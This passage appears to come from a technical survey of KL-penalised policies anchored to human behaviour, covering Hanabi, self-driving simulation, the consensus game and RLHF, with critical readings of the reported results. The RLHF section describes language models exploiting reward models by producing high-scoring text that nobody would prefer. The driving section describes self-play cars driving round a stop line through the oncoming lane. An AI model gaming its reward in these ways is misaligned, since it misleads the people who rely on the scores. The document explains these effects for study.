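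At λ = 10, search added about two points to the score without making predictions worse. Accuracy rose slightly, but this could be due to chance. Search was especially good at preventing the team from losing all its lives, because actions that risk this have much lower values than the alternatives.

### Why approximate beliefs can work

Each searching player assumes that the partner follows the imitation policy, as does the network that predicts hidden cards, but this is false when both players search. Without a penalty, the score falls from 22.8 when one player searches to 20.0 when both do, but with every penalty tested, it rises.

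The formula for the penalised policy helps explain this. If the values of the actions differ by at most d points, search changes the probability of each action by a factor of at most exp(d/λ). To judge whether a hinted card is playable, a player considers how likely the partner was to give that hint if the card was playable and if it was not, and compares the two probabilities. Search can change both by up to this factor, in opposite directions, so the player's odds can be wrong by a factor of at most exp(2d/λ).

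With d = 1 and λ = 10, this factor is 1.22. If a hint implies odds of 6 to 1 under the imitation policy, the true odds are between about 4.9 and 7.3 to 1. This limit applies to one hint from a partner who samples actions from the penalised policy. Errors can build up over several hints.

The limit does not explain the high scores at λ = 0.5, because the factor could be as large as 55. A better explanation is that search corrected many mistakes while mostly preserving the human signalling conventions, as Jacob and colleagues saw in the games.

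Approximate beliefs lower the score even when only one player searches. Without a penalty, search scored 22.8 with the network's predictions and 23.5 with exact beliefs. The network is probably less accurate in situations that the imitation policy rarely reaches, which may be why a light penalty did slightly better than none.

### Training a partner in three stages

Hu and colleagues used these methods to build piKL3, an agent meant to play with people. The first stage, piKL-IL, produces the model of human players of different strengths described earlier. Two copies of the regularised search play together, each with a weight drawn from a distribution centred on 1, 2, 5 or 10. The original clone remains the anchor throughout. Generating 250,000 games took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors. A policy trained to imitate these games scored between 21.8 and 22.7 when playing with itself, depending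 on the weight it received as input, compared with 19.7 for the original clone.

The next stage, piKL-BR, trains a best response to those simulated players by Q-learning. Apart from discounting, each update moves the estimated value of an action towards

r + Q(s′, a′), where a′ maximises Q(s′, a) + λ log τ(a|s′).

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the situation at the player's next turn. Ordinary Q-learning would choose a′ using Q alone. Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so an action that people choose 100 times less often than another must be worth at least 0.46 points more for the agent to prefer it.

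A trained network can still make severe mistakes when a partner does something unfamiliar, so in the final stage the agent searches before each move, with λ = 2 and the best response as the anchor. A difference of 0.2 points changes the odds between two actions by only about 10%, but if one action would lose the last life and with it 18 points, its odds fall by a factor of about 8,000. This stage keeps the agent close to human play only indirectly, because the anchor is the trained best response rather than the clone.

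### Tests with people

Hu and colleagues recruited 56 people, from newcomers to experts, through social media and Hanabi communities. Each played one game with piKL3, one with an ordinary best response to the clone, and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The games were anonymous and had no chat, and both agents waited before moving so that they would be harder to identify. The table shows average scores and standard errors. The first row includes two newcomers.

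| Participants | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 ± 1.5 | 16.7 ± 1.3 | 17.2 ± 1.3 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 ± 2.7 | 14.8 ± 2.4 | 14.5 ± 2.6 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 19.5 ± 1.6 | 18.5 ± 1.8 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 ± 0.6 | 16.9 ± 2.4 | 19.3 ± 2.1 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 was a better partner for strangers than the human experts were. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference is 2.6 points with a standard error of about 2 if we treat the scores as independent. The two agents did about equally well. The clearest difference is that experts scored higher with one another than with the ordinary best response, probably because they share well-known conventions.

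In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games, knowing which one they were playing with. With piKL3, they averaged 22.2 points over 113 games and achieved the maximum score in 32% of them. With the ordinary best response, they averaged 21.2 points over 111 games and achieved the maximum score in 23%. The paper gives p-values of 0.097 for the scores and 0.058 for the perfect games, which match one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.11. The standard errors treat every game as independent, although the same experts played repeatedly. These experiments do not establish that piKL3 is the better partner for experts, though it may well be, and they did not test its three stages separately.

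### Coordinating without human data

Other methods try to avoid arbitrary conventions without records of human play. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates one approach with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Nine levers give a reward of 1 if both choose the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9 if both choose it. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but strangers who each pick one of them at random match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. The tenth lever is the sensible choice because it is the only one that stands out.

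Other-play finds such solutions by randomly relabelling the interchangeable parts of the game for each agent's training partner. In Hanabi these parts are the colours, so the agents cannot give red a special meaning that blue lacks. In preliminary tests, other-play agents scored higher with people than self-play agents did. But colours and ranks are not interchangeable, so relabelling cannot determine whether a colour hint or a rank hint should mean "play this card".

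Off-belief learning removes more conventions by controlling how agents interpret past actions. In *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), the agent assumes that a fixed policy π₀ produced all past actions, but that everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. The new policy has the same form as the penalised policy with a uniform anchor, where Q(a) is the expected score under these assumptions. When π₀ is random, a hint conveys only its literal content, but the agent still learns to give useful hints because it expects its partner to act on them. Such agents scored 20.9 with one another. Repeating the procedure with π₁ in place of π₀ produces second-level agents, which can infer that a partner had a reason for its choice. Each level has a unique solution, so separately trained agents should agree on it.

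*The Convention Gap* found that agents at higher levels rely more on what hints imply. The difference between the predicted and actual failure rates rose from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, not far below the 26.2 for human pairs. However, agents that infer as much from hints as people do can still draw different conclusions from them.

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) compared several methods using simulated human partners. They built them by cloning players from 101,096 two-player games on hanab.live and then improving the clones through self-play with a KL penalty. The penalty was needed to preserve the players' conventions. In a separate test, training without it reduced the agent's accuracy in predicting human actions from 67% to 33%, and the agent played badly with the clone it had started from.

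The competing agents could learn from only 1,858 human games. When paired with the simulated partners, self-play with a human penalty averaged 12.8 points and a best response to a clone averaged 19.4. Off-belief learning at level 4 scored 21.0 without any human data, while other-play scored 13.9. A best response to a clone trained on the full dataset scored 22.6, but it had learned from the same games as its partners. The value of a human anchor therefore depends heavily on how much data there is to train it.

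### Anchors from written instructions

People who play together often agree on a convention in words. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, wrote conventions as instructions and used them to build the anchor. One instruction was to play the cards that the agent's partner identified by colour, and another was to do the same for rank. For each type of action, they gave the language model GPT-3.5 the instruction and the partner's last action, and asked whether the agent should take an action of that type. The anchor gave a higher probability to actions for which the model was more likely to answer "yes".

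This anchor could not play Hanabi well, since the language model's input left out the rules and most of the game. It served to favour one convention while reinforcement learning found a strong policy that used it. Hu and Sadigh used the same kind of penalised Q-learning as piKL-BR, but started from an off-belief agent and reduced the penalty during training. The agents scored about 23.8 in self-play, almost the same as without an instruction, and relied much more on the kind of hint they were told to use.

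In a test with ten people, participants averaged 18.7 points with the instructed agent when they had read its instruction and 7.8 when they had not. They averaged 9.8 with an agent trained without an instruction. The anchor gave the agent a convention that people could learn from a short description, but it did not make the agent easier to play with for people who had not read that description. The experiment did not include a description of the uninstructed agent's strategy, so it cannot show how much one would have helped.

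Chirra and colleagues built a more detailed anchor by having their language models write code that follows the beginners' conventions used on hanab.live. A neural network then learned by self-play with an added penalty of −0.2 log π(a), where a is the action the code would choose. Because the anchor τ puts all its probability on a, this penalty is 0.2 times the reversed divergence, D(τ‖π). The usual direction, D(π‖τ), would penalise any departure from the code infinitely.

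They tested the agents with the simulated partners of Dizdarević and colleagues and with Will-Hanabi, a program that follows the written conventions.

| Agent | With simulated human partners | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Code written by Claude Fable 5.1 from the conventions | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Self-play with code by Claude Fable 5.1 as anchor | 21.0 | 21.7 |
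| Self-play with code by GPT-6 Astra as anchor | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Off-belief learning did well with one kind of partner and very badly with the other, even though both follow versions of the same conventions. The agents with a code anchor did well with both, without training on recorded human games. Written conventions are therefore a promising substitute for human data when players have already agreed on them.

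Neither of these recent comparisons involved people. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) had 94 participants play Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and an agent trained by reinforcement learning, but it was designed to develop questionnaires about cooperation, not to compare training methods. How piKL3 would compare with off-belief learning or a code anchor when the partners are human is still unknown.

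## Driving among human drivers

Traffic poses the same problem as Diplomacy. Each driver has a separate destination, but all depend on shared conventions about who goes first and how much room to leave. Self-play can produce simulated cars that rarely hit each other but behave in ways no human driver expects. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that such cars may drive closer together than human reaction times allow, because each car only encounters copies of itself.

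### What cars learn from self-play

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, without human driving data. They then staged 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the side road's yield line changed the outcome of only one encounter. A car that drives this way might pull out of a side road in front of a human driver who expects it to wait.

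This is partly because the reward included nothing for yielding at those lines. The cars lost reward for crossing the stop line at a red light, but some drove round the end of the line through the oncoming lane.

A more detailed reward can help. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without human data, and it outperformed earlier systems in recorded scenes with human traffic. According to Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, this took nine individually tuned reward terms and random variation in the simulated conditions. Human knowledge of driving entered through the reward instead of recordings.

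Self-play policies trained with a simple reward do worse among unfamiliar cars. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), one such policy scored 59 out of 100 in difficult scenes when the surrounding cars also used a simple self-play policy, but between 37 and 47 with seven other kinds of traffic. The researchers conclude that it had overfitted to its training partners. However, a rule-based planner, which had no training partners, also scored highest with the self-play traffic, so that traffic may be easier to drive among.

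### From planning to training

The Diplomacy agents ran a new search before each move. A car has to adjust its steering and speed several times a second, so the driving methods apply the penalty during training instead. They add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and the finished network chooses each action without search. The rest of the loss usually comes from PPO, which limits how much each update changes the policy. Steering and acceleration are continuous, but these methods divide them into a finite number of options, so they can still calculate the KL divergence as a sum over actions.

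The planning theorems do not apply to this kind of training. They assume that in every round a player finds the exact policy that maximises its past regularised utility, knowing what each action would have earned. A neural network changes in small, noisy steps, based on the actions the cars happened to try. It also uses the same weights in every situation, so an update that improves its driving in one can worsen it in another. The convergence theorem for two opposed players would not apply anyway, because a traffic scene can contain dozens of drivers who all gain by avoiding collisions.

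Driving also lacks a known reward. The rules of Diplomacy define the score, but nobody has written down everything human drivers care about. Cornelisse and Vinitsky rely on imitation to supply what their simple reward leaves out, but acknowledge that the KL penalty may not be able to do this.

### Human-Regularized PPO

Their method, Human-Regularized PPO (HR-PPO), minimises

(1 − λ) L_PPO + λ D(τ‖π),

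where L_PPO is the ordinary PPO loss. The data came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of nine-second recordings of real traffic. Cornelisse and Vinitsky cloned the anchor from one car in each of 200 scenes, or 30 minutes of driving in total. They then trained the policy in the same scenes for 140 million steps. A car earned 1 for reaching the recorded driver's final position, and the simulator removed cars that collided or left the road.

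They tried penalty weights λ from 0.001 to 0.2 and chose 0.06. PPO rescales its estimates of how much better each action was than expected, so this λ is not the amount of reward deducted per nat of divergence from human behaviour, and it cannot be compared directly with the weights used in Diplomacy.

The table gives results for 10,000 new scenes. In self-play, one policy controls every car. In replay, it controls a single car while the others repeat their recorded movements.

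| Policy | Reached goal, self-play (%) | Collisions, self-play (%) | Reached goal, replay (%) | Collisions, replay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.2 | 14.1 | 44.0 | 14.4 |
| Self-play without penalty | 85.7 | 8.9 | 67.4 | 27.3 |
| HR-PPO | 86.7 | 6.4 | 76.3 | 14.7 |

When the trained cars drove among recorded human drivers, the penalty nearly halved their collision rate. HR-PPO collided about as often as the anchor but reached its goal much more often. The benefit was clearest where routes crossed. In the training scenes, cars trained without the penalty collided 40% to 65% of the time when their route crossed at least one other. HR-PPO's collision rate stayed within about 8 percentage points of its self-play rate.

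HR-PPO also drove more like the recorded drivers. Its average displacement error, which measures distance from the human's path over time, was 0.54, compared with 1.32 without the penalty and 0.31 for the anchor. The printed formula divides by the number of time steps outside the square root, which makes these values much smaller than ordinary averages. If the researchers used the formula as printed, an error of 0.54 means that the car was typically several metres from where the human had been.

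The penalty may slightly raise the collision rate when all the cars use the same policy. Across ten training runs of each method on 50 scenes, the collision rate averaged 5.0% for HR-PPO and 3.3% for ordinary self-play. The much larger gain in replay appears to come from a single run of each method.

### What the reversed penalty does in training

HR-PPO uses D(τ‖π), whereas piKL uses D(π‖τ). The only term in HR-PPO's divergence that depends on the policy is −Σ τ(a) log π(a), which is the behaviour-cloning loss with the anchor's probabilities in place of a recorded action. The penalty therefore continues the cloning during self-play, using the anchor's predictions as targets in the states the cars reach. Some of these states may be unlike any in the recordings, and the anchor is less reliable in such states.

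The reversed divergence penalises a policy less for adding rare actions but heavily for abandoning common ones. Suppose the anchor assigns a probability of one in a million to braking and the rest to continuing. For a policy that brakes half the time, the reversed divergence is 0.69 nats, while the divergence in piKL's direction is 6.2 nats. The difference matters when the anchor was trained on very little data and its predictions are overconfident.

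The drawback appears when the common action is dangerous. Take λ = 0.075 and apply the solutions given earlier for a single decision:

| Extra reward for braking | Probability of braking, reversed penalty | Probability of braking, piKL's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 0.0004% |
| 2 | 96% | 99.9997% |

The reversed penalty lets the car make a small improvement that piKL's penalty would rule out. But when continuing would cause a crash, the reversed penalty still leaves a 4% chance that the car continues. Training only approximates these solutions, and a crash usually takes several bad choices in a row, so the figures illustrate the difference between the penalties but don't predict real collision rates.

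### A large traffic model as the anchor

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the small clone with a large model of traffic. The model represents driving as a sequence of tokens, each standing for one of 200 short movements, and predicts every vehicle's next token much as a language model predicts the next word. It receives the whole scene and its history as input, while the self-play policy receives only what is near its own car. The policy is also much smaller, with about 65,000 parameters compared with the model's 3.2 million.

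SPACeR adds two terms to the usual PPO objective. One is a penalty β D(π‖τ), with the divergence taken in the same direction as in piKL. The other is a reward of α log τ(a) for each action a, which is higher when the traffic model assigns the action a higher probability.

The traffic model learned from about 500,000 scenes, or 1,250 hours of driving, counting one vehicle per scene. The policy then trained for a billion steps in 10,000 scenes. In the main experiments, pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths during training, so these paths were further human data.

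The main test was the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which simulates each scene 32 times. Its score, from 0 to 1, measures how probable the recorded speeds, distances and road positions are, judging by the simulations. The first column gives this overall score, and the second gives the score for motion alone, such as speed and acceleration.

| Method | Realism | Realism of motion |
|---|---|---|
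| Self-play without penalty | 0.710 | 0.327 |
| HR-PPO | 0.716 | 0.341 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 0.411 |
| SMART, imitation | 0.720 | 0.450 |
| CAT-K, imitation with further training in simulation | 0.766 | 0.490 |

CAT-K, which also served as SPACeR's anchor, remained the most realistic, but its cars collided in 6% of cases and left the road in 9%. Chang and colleagues report lower rates for SPACeR, which also simulates scenes about nine times as fast. Speed matters because SPACeR is meant to provide traffic for testing other self-driving systems. In a post for Applied Intuition, a simulation software company, Chang and Rangesh (2026) describe SPACeR's integration into the company's products.

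The comparison with HR-PPO does not show how much the additional data helped, because HR-PPO's clone had also learned from the full dataset here. However, HR-PPO's penalty weight was only 0.01, since larger values made training unstable. With the tokenised model, weights of up to 1 gave similar results. Training SPACeR with a much smaller traffic model, whose realism score was only 0.636, still produced a policy that scored 0.732. The kind of anchor and how heavily it can be weighted in training may therefore matter more than its accuracy.

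The KL penalty did nearly all the work. Adding it to the basic reward raised realism from 0.70 to 0.73, while adding the likelihood reward alone lowered it to 0.69. The reason becomes clear when we average the likelihood reward over the policy's actions:

Σ π(a) log τ(a) = −D(π‖τ) − H(π).

The likelihood reward includes the KL penalty, but it also penalises entropy, which pushes the policy towards a single action. Chang and colleagues found that entropy fell when they used the likelihood reward alone. With the KL penalty, they could remove the reward for reaching a goal, and realism rose slightly.

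They also compared how 38 driving planners rank in different kinds of traffic. Rankings in SPACeR traffic agreed less with rankings in replayed traffic than those in CAT-K traffic did. The researchers interpret this as a sign that SPACeR's cars react more realistically, but unrealistic traffic could also lower the agreement, so this is weak evidence.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues returned to a small clone but greatly increased the amount of self-play. Their policy trained for 20 billion steps, equivalent to 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Its loss is

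L_PPO + λ E[D(τ‖π)],

where the average E is over the states the policy visits. A car earned 1 for reaching its goal and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Only the anchor imitated human actions, and the researchers trained versions of it on amounts of driving ranging from 10 minutes to 30 hours. They compared the results with self-play without a penalty and with SMART.

The next table shows results for 10,000 new scenes with replayed traffic. A collision counts as the car's fault if it was moving towards a vehicle in front of it.

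| Method | Human driving imitated | All collisions (%) | At-fault collisions (%) | Left the road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without penalty | None | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
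| SMART | 30 minutes | 17.9 | 12.5 | 16.8 |
| SMART, further trained in simulation | 52 days | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

With 30 minutes of human driving data, the penalty cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, to less than half the rate of SMART, which used 52 days of data. But cars left the road more than twice as often with the penalty as without it, so the sum of the two failure rates fell only from 2.7% to 2.1%.

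The anchor itself drove poorly. Trained on 30 minutes of data, it completed only 37% of the replay scenes without colliding or leaving the road. The policy could still learn from the anchor how people move, while learning to avoid mistakes through self-play.

The penalty clearly slowed the cars. PPO discounts future rewards, so a car gets more reward by arriving early. Episodes lasted 3.8 seconds on average without the penalty and 6.4 seconds with it. The penalty also reduced the cars' average error along the direction of travel from 13.3 to 5.6 metres, and their average sideways error from 2.4 to 1.3 metres. In videos, the cars trained with the penalty kept longer gaps and yielded more at intersections.

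Collisions also seem to have become less severe. The share that changed the car's velocity by more than 15 miles per hour was 23.3% without the penalty and 2.0% with it. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the 2.0% is roughly one crash and the figures for the unpenalised cars are inconsistent. The paper gives an average change of 2.1 metres per second for those cars, but the shares it reports above 5 and 15 miles per hour imply at least 2.4.

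Cornelisse and colleagues compared λ = 0.075 only with λ = 0, so their experiments provide little evidence about the effect of λ. In the earlier HR-PPO experiments, cars left the road more often as the penalty increased, because they copied more of the anchor's mistakes. A better anchor might therefore justify a heavier penalty.

### Does so little human data suffice?

Using more than 30 minutes of data hardly reduces at-fault collisions. Realism rises from 0.680 without the penalty to 0.725 with a 30-minute anchor, and more data does not raise it further. It remains below SMART's 0.755, and Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the anchor's quality limits it. The realism score is also imperfect. Chang and colleagues show a simulated car that loses marks for continuing safely along a road because the recorded driver turned into a car park.

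Additional data has more room to help in harder scenes. In the 200 scenes where paths crossed most often, cars with an anchor trained on 30 minutes of data had an at-fault collision rate of 2.6%, compared with 4.9% without a penalty. With 30 hours of data the rate was 2.1%, and SMART's was 2.7%. The paper states that its method keeps the same margin over SMART in these scenes, but most of its advantage in at-fault collisions disappears. SMART still completed far fewer scenes.

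The 30-minute figure also leaves out other information taken from human driving. Self-play used maps, starting positions and goals from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, which contain 125 hours of driving. Each goal was the place a human driver had reached by the end of the recording. With only ten scenes for self-play, the policy trained with the same 30-minute anchor had an at-fault collision rate of 14%. The policy therefore needs few examples of human actions if it can practise in many realistic situations.

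Such situations need not come from recorded trips. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained an anchor policy to imitate driving in Boston, then adapted it to Singapore using a local map, speed limits and traffic density. They used the reversed penalty with λ = 0.08. The success rate rose from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on the version, and realism rose from 0.680 to at least 0.757. Policies trained by self-play without human data also reached their goals reliably but were less realistic.

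People drive on opposite sides of the road in the two cities, so the policy had to abandon the anchor's convention about which side to use. It could do this because the simulated starting positions and goals followed the local lanes, and keeping to the wrong side led to failures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss local customs that a map does not show, such as how readily drivers let others merge.

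A policy can also do well in simulated traffic without a human anchor. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with a policy trained by self-play on 100 billion steps. They returned to situations where it had failed, tried more cautious or aggressive driving, and trained it to copy the attempts that succeeded without harming other vehicles. The resulting policy scored best on the benchmark of Distelzweig and colleagues with all eight kinds of traffic. That benchmark rewards safe arrival, comfort and good lane position, but does not test whether a car drives like a person.

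None of these experiments tested the penalised policies with real drivers. The other vehicles were replayed recordings, rule-based cars or copies of trained policies. A replayed driver cannot brake or hesitate in response to the tested car, or take advantage of its caution, and may hit it from behind if it slows down unexpectedly. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained cars directly against replays, at-fault collisions against replays fell to 0.2% or 0.3%, but the cars did worse when they all shared one policy, so a good replay score can reflect adaptation to traffic that never reacts.

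Rule-based cars react, but only in a limited way. In the 200 difficult scenes, a 30-minute anchor reduced at-fault collisions with them from 3.8% to 2.8%, but the share of trips completed without a collision or leaving the road stayed at 89%. Cornelisse and Vinitsky write that only real-world driving can truly show whether a policy is compatible with people. As an intermediate step, they suggest putting human drivers into the simulation through virtual reality.

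## Language models

A language model is a policy whose actions are words. Some researchers have run piKL-Hedge on language models to choose between possible answers or to predict how people interpret one another. Much more often, developers add a KL penalty when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. Both methods use the same objective, but in training the penalty has little to do with imitating people.

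### The consensus game

A language model can answer a multiple-choice question by generating an answer or by judging each option as correct or incorrect, and the two methods often disagree. In *The Consensus Game* (2023), Jacob, Shen and colleagues used piKL-Hedge to reconcile them without training the model further.

The game has two players, a generator and a discriminator. The generator privately receives a label, "correct" or "incorrect", each with probability 1/2. It then chooses one of the candidate answers. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses the label, and both players receive a reward of 1 if the guess is right.

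This reward does not depend on the truth. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the players can earn the maximum by treating "Nairobi" as the correct answer and "Honolulu" as an incorrect one. Their only source of factual knowledge is the anchors, which come from the language model's probabilities. The generator's anchor τ_G(y|v) is based on how likely the model is to produce answer y when a prompt asks for an answer with label v. The researchers divide this probability by the answer's total probability under both labels, so an answer gains nothing from being likely under both. They rescale the discriminator's judgements in a similar way.

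After t rounds, the generator's average payoff for answer y is

Q_G(y|v) = (1/2t) Σ π_D(v|y),

where the sum runs over the discriminator's past policies and the factor of ½ is the chance of each label. The generator puts this payoff into the piKL-Hedge update given earlier, with τ_G as its anchor. The discriminator does the same with the roles exchanged. Jacob, Shen and colleagues set λ and η to 0.1 and ran 5,000 rounds per question, which takes about 0.2 seconds. They then ranked the answers by either player's final policy.

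Suppose there are only two candidates, Honolulu and Chicago, and the anchors are as follows.

| Probability | Anchor | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Generator chooses Honolulu when the label is "correct" | 40% | 99% |
| Generator chooses Honolulu when the label is "incorrect" | 50% | 0.7% |
| Discriminator judges Honolulu correct | 80% | 99.8% |
| Discriminator judges Chicago correct | 40% | 0.5% |

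At first the generator favours Chicago and the discriminator favours Honolulu. The discriminator's preference is stronger, so the average payoffs gradually shift towards Honolulu for both players, who then reinforce each other's preference for it.

The final probabilities are much more extreme than the anchors because the penalty is light. At λ = 0.1, the payoffs can multiply the odds between two answers by up to e⁵, or about 148. Calling Chicago correct is also an equilibrium, and the anchors only determine which of the two the players reach, as in the example of the two drivers. If both anchors leaned towards Chicago, the players would settle on it just as firmly, so their final confidence reflects their agreement rather than the strength of the evidence.

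The regret bounds apply here, but the convergence theorem does not, because it covers two opposed players and these players share a reward. The researchers report that the policies still converged well in practice.

They tested the method on LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives percentage accuracy on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC-Challenge), reading comprehension (RACE-High) and helpful, honest and harmless behaviour (HHH). "Rescaled" means the generator's anchor without the game, and the last column uses the discriminator's final policy.

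| Test | Model | Generating | Judging | Rescaled | Consensus game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7B | 30.4 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 39.9 |
| MMLU | 13B | 41.7 | 41.9 | 41.7 | 45.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7B | 47.3 | 42.7 | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 13B | 51.9 | 48.5 | 59.3 | 61.4 |
| RACE-High | 7B | 46.4 | 46.0 | 53.1 | 56.4 |
| RACE-High | 13B | 47.9 | 55.1 | 58.9 | 62.8 |
| HHH | 7B | 59.3 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 71.5 |
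| HHH | 13B | 60.2 | 69.2 | 57.9 | 61.1 |

On ARC-Challenge and RACE-High, rescaling accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary generation, and the game adds another two to four points. The game's main advantage is that it usually about matched the better of the two original methods, or beat both, without anyone having to know in advance which was better. The 13B model on HHH is an exception. Setting λ to 0.01 for the generator and 1 for the discriminator, which gives more weight to the better judge, raised its accuracy to 70.6%. On school mathematics problems, applying the method to 20 sampled solutions worked about as well as a majority vote.

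With the game, the 7B model scored 58.3% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 56.0% for the 65B model of the same family using ordinary generation. These models date from early 2023. The results do not show whether the method would help current models, which often reason at length before they answer.

### How people interpret words

In the consensus game, both anchors come from a language model. *Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023) uses almost the same game to model human conversation. A speaker chooses an utterance to convey a meaning, and a listener tries to recover that meaning. The anchors here represent what words mean by default, and piKL-Hedge finds policies that communicate well while staying close to those meanings.

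The model explains why "Avery ate some of the cookies" suggests that Avery did not eat all of them, although "some" would be literally true either way. Suppose both meanings are equally likely. By default, a speaker who means "all" says "some" half the time, and a listener who hears "some" takes it to mean "all" half the time. But "all" is clearer, so the speaker gets a higher reward for saying it. The listener then has less reason to take "some" to mean "all", which makes "all" an even better choice for the speaker. In equilibrium, the listener takes "some" to mean "all" 43% of the time at λ = 1 and less than 1% of the time at λ = 0.1.

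The model also explains a subtler inference. "I got the car to start" suggests something was unusual, whereas "I started the car" does not. When longer phrases are penalised and ordinary events are more common than unusual ones, speakers at equilibrium keep the longer phrase for the unusual event. The best-known earlier model, Rational Speech Acts, needs substantial changes to predict this.

The numerical results give little reason to prefer the new model to Rational Speech Acts. Across four tasks in which people rated possible interpretations, the correlation with human judgements was 0.960 for the new model and 0.951 for Rational Speech Acts, each with its best settings. In a task where speakers described one of three colours, the new model identified the intended colour 83.6% of the time, compared with 83.4% for Rational Speech Acts and 83.3% for a listener that did no strategic reasoning.

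### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The more common use of the penalty is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses from a language model, and a separate reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. The language model then learns to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ D(π‖τ),

where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that the anchor τ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, usually one already tuned to follow instructions. According to another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually apply the score at the end of the response and spread the penalty over its tokens, the words or parts of words that the model produces one at a time.

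This is piKL's single-decision objective with a whole response as the action, so its solution is again π(y|x) ∝ τ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ). There are too many possible responses to calculate this policy directly, and training only approximates it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the formula in reverse, to find a reward for which a given policy π is the solution. That reward is λ log(π(y|x)/τ(y|x)) plus a constant that cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers can therefore adjust π until these implied rewards fit the recorded preferences, without training a reward model.

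Although the formula is the same, the anchor is not a clone of human behaviour. Its training may include demonstrations written by people, but these show how an assistant should respond rather than how people talk to each other. Much of the text in current training recipes also comes from other models.

RLHF also normally has only one player, so the policy has no other players to predict and no equilibrium to choose. In Diplomacy, the KL penalty improves the agent's predictions of other players and favours the conventions people use.

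The KL penalty mainly serves to limit exploitation of the reward model. The reward model's scores are most reliable for responses like those people have compared, and a policy that moves far from them may find text that scores highly but that nobody would prefer. Offline reinforcement learning uses the penalty for much the same reason. The protection is limited, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports similar exploitation at every penalty weight from 0 to 0.1. Developers also use the penalty to preserve fluent language and skills the model learned earlier.

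### How reward grows with distance

In an early Anthropic study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured how far RLHF moves a model and penalised this divergence with a weight of only 0.001. The divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1. A difference of 0.1 in reward between two responses means that people should prefer the higher-scoring one about 52.5% of the time. They wrote that the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary".

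As training progressed, the score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. Plotting the score against this square root gave roughly parallel lines for models of different sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. A proposed explanation is that, for small changes in the policy, the score changes in proportion to the size of the change, while the KL divergence changes in proportion to the square of that size.

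The formula for the best policy gives the slope. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores of the anchor's responses. When λ is large, the best policy is approximately τ(y)[1 + (r(y) − r̄)/λ], where r̄ is the average score. It raises the expected score by σ²/λ and has a divergence of σ²/(2λ²), so

gain in score = σ √(2D).

If the scores are normally distributed, the increase in expected score is proportional to the square root of the divergence, however large the divergence is. A divergence of 0.5 nats raises the expected score by one standard deviation, 2 nats by two, and 8 nats by four. Bai and colleagues guessed that this relation, linear in the square root, might be an upper limit. It is one for normally distributed scores, because no policy with the same divergence can achieve a higher expected score than the best penalised policy.

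They also conjectured that training may only select among the model's existing behaviours while the relation stays linear, and teach it new skills once the relation stops being linear. The vertical axis shows the score from a learned model, and they found that high scores overstated how much people liked the responses.

### Preference games

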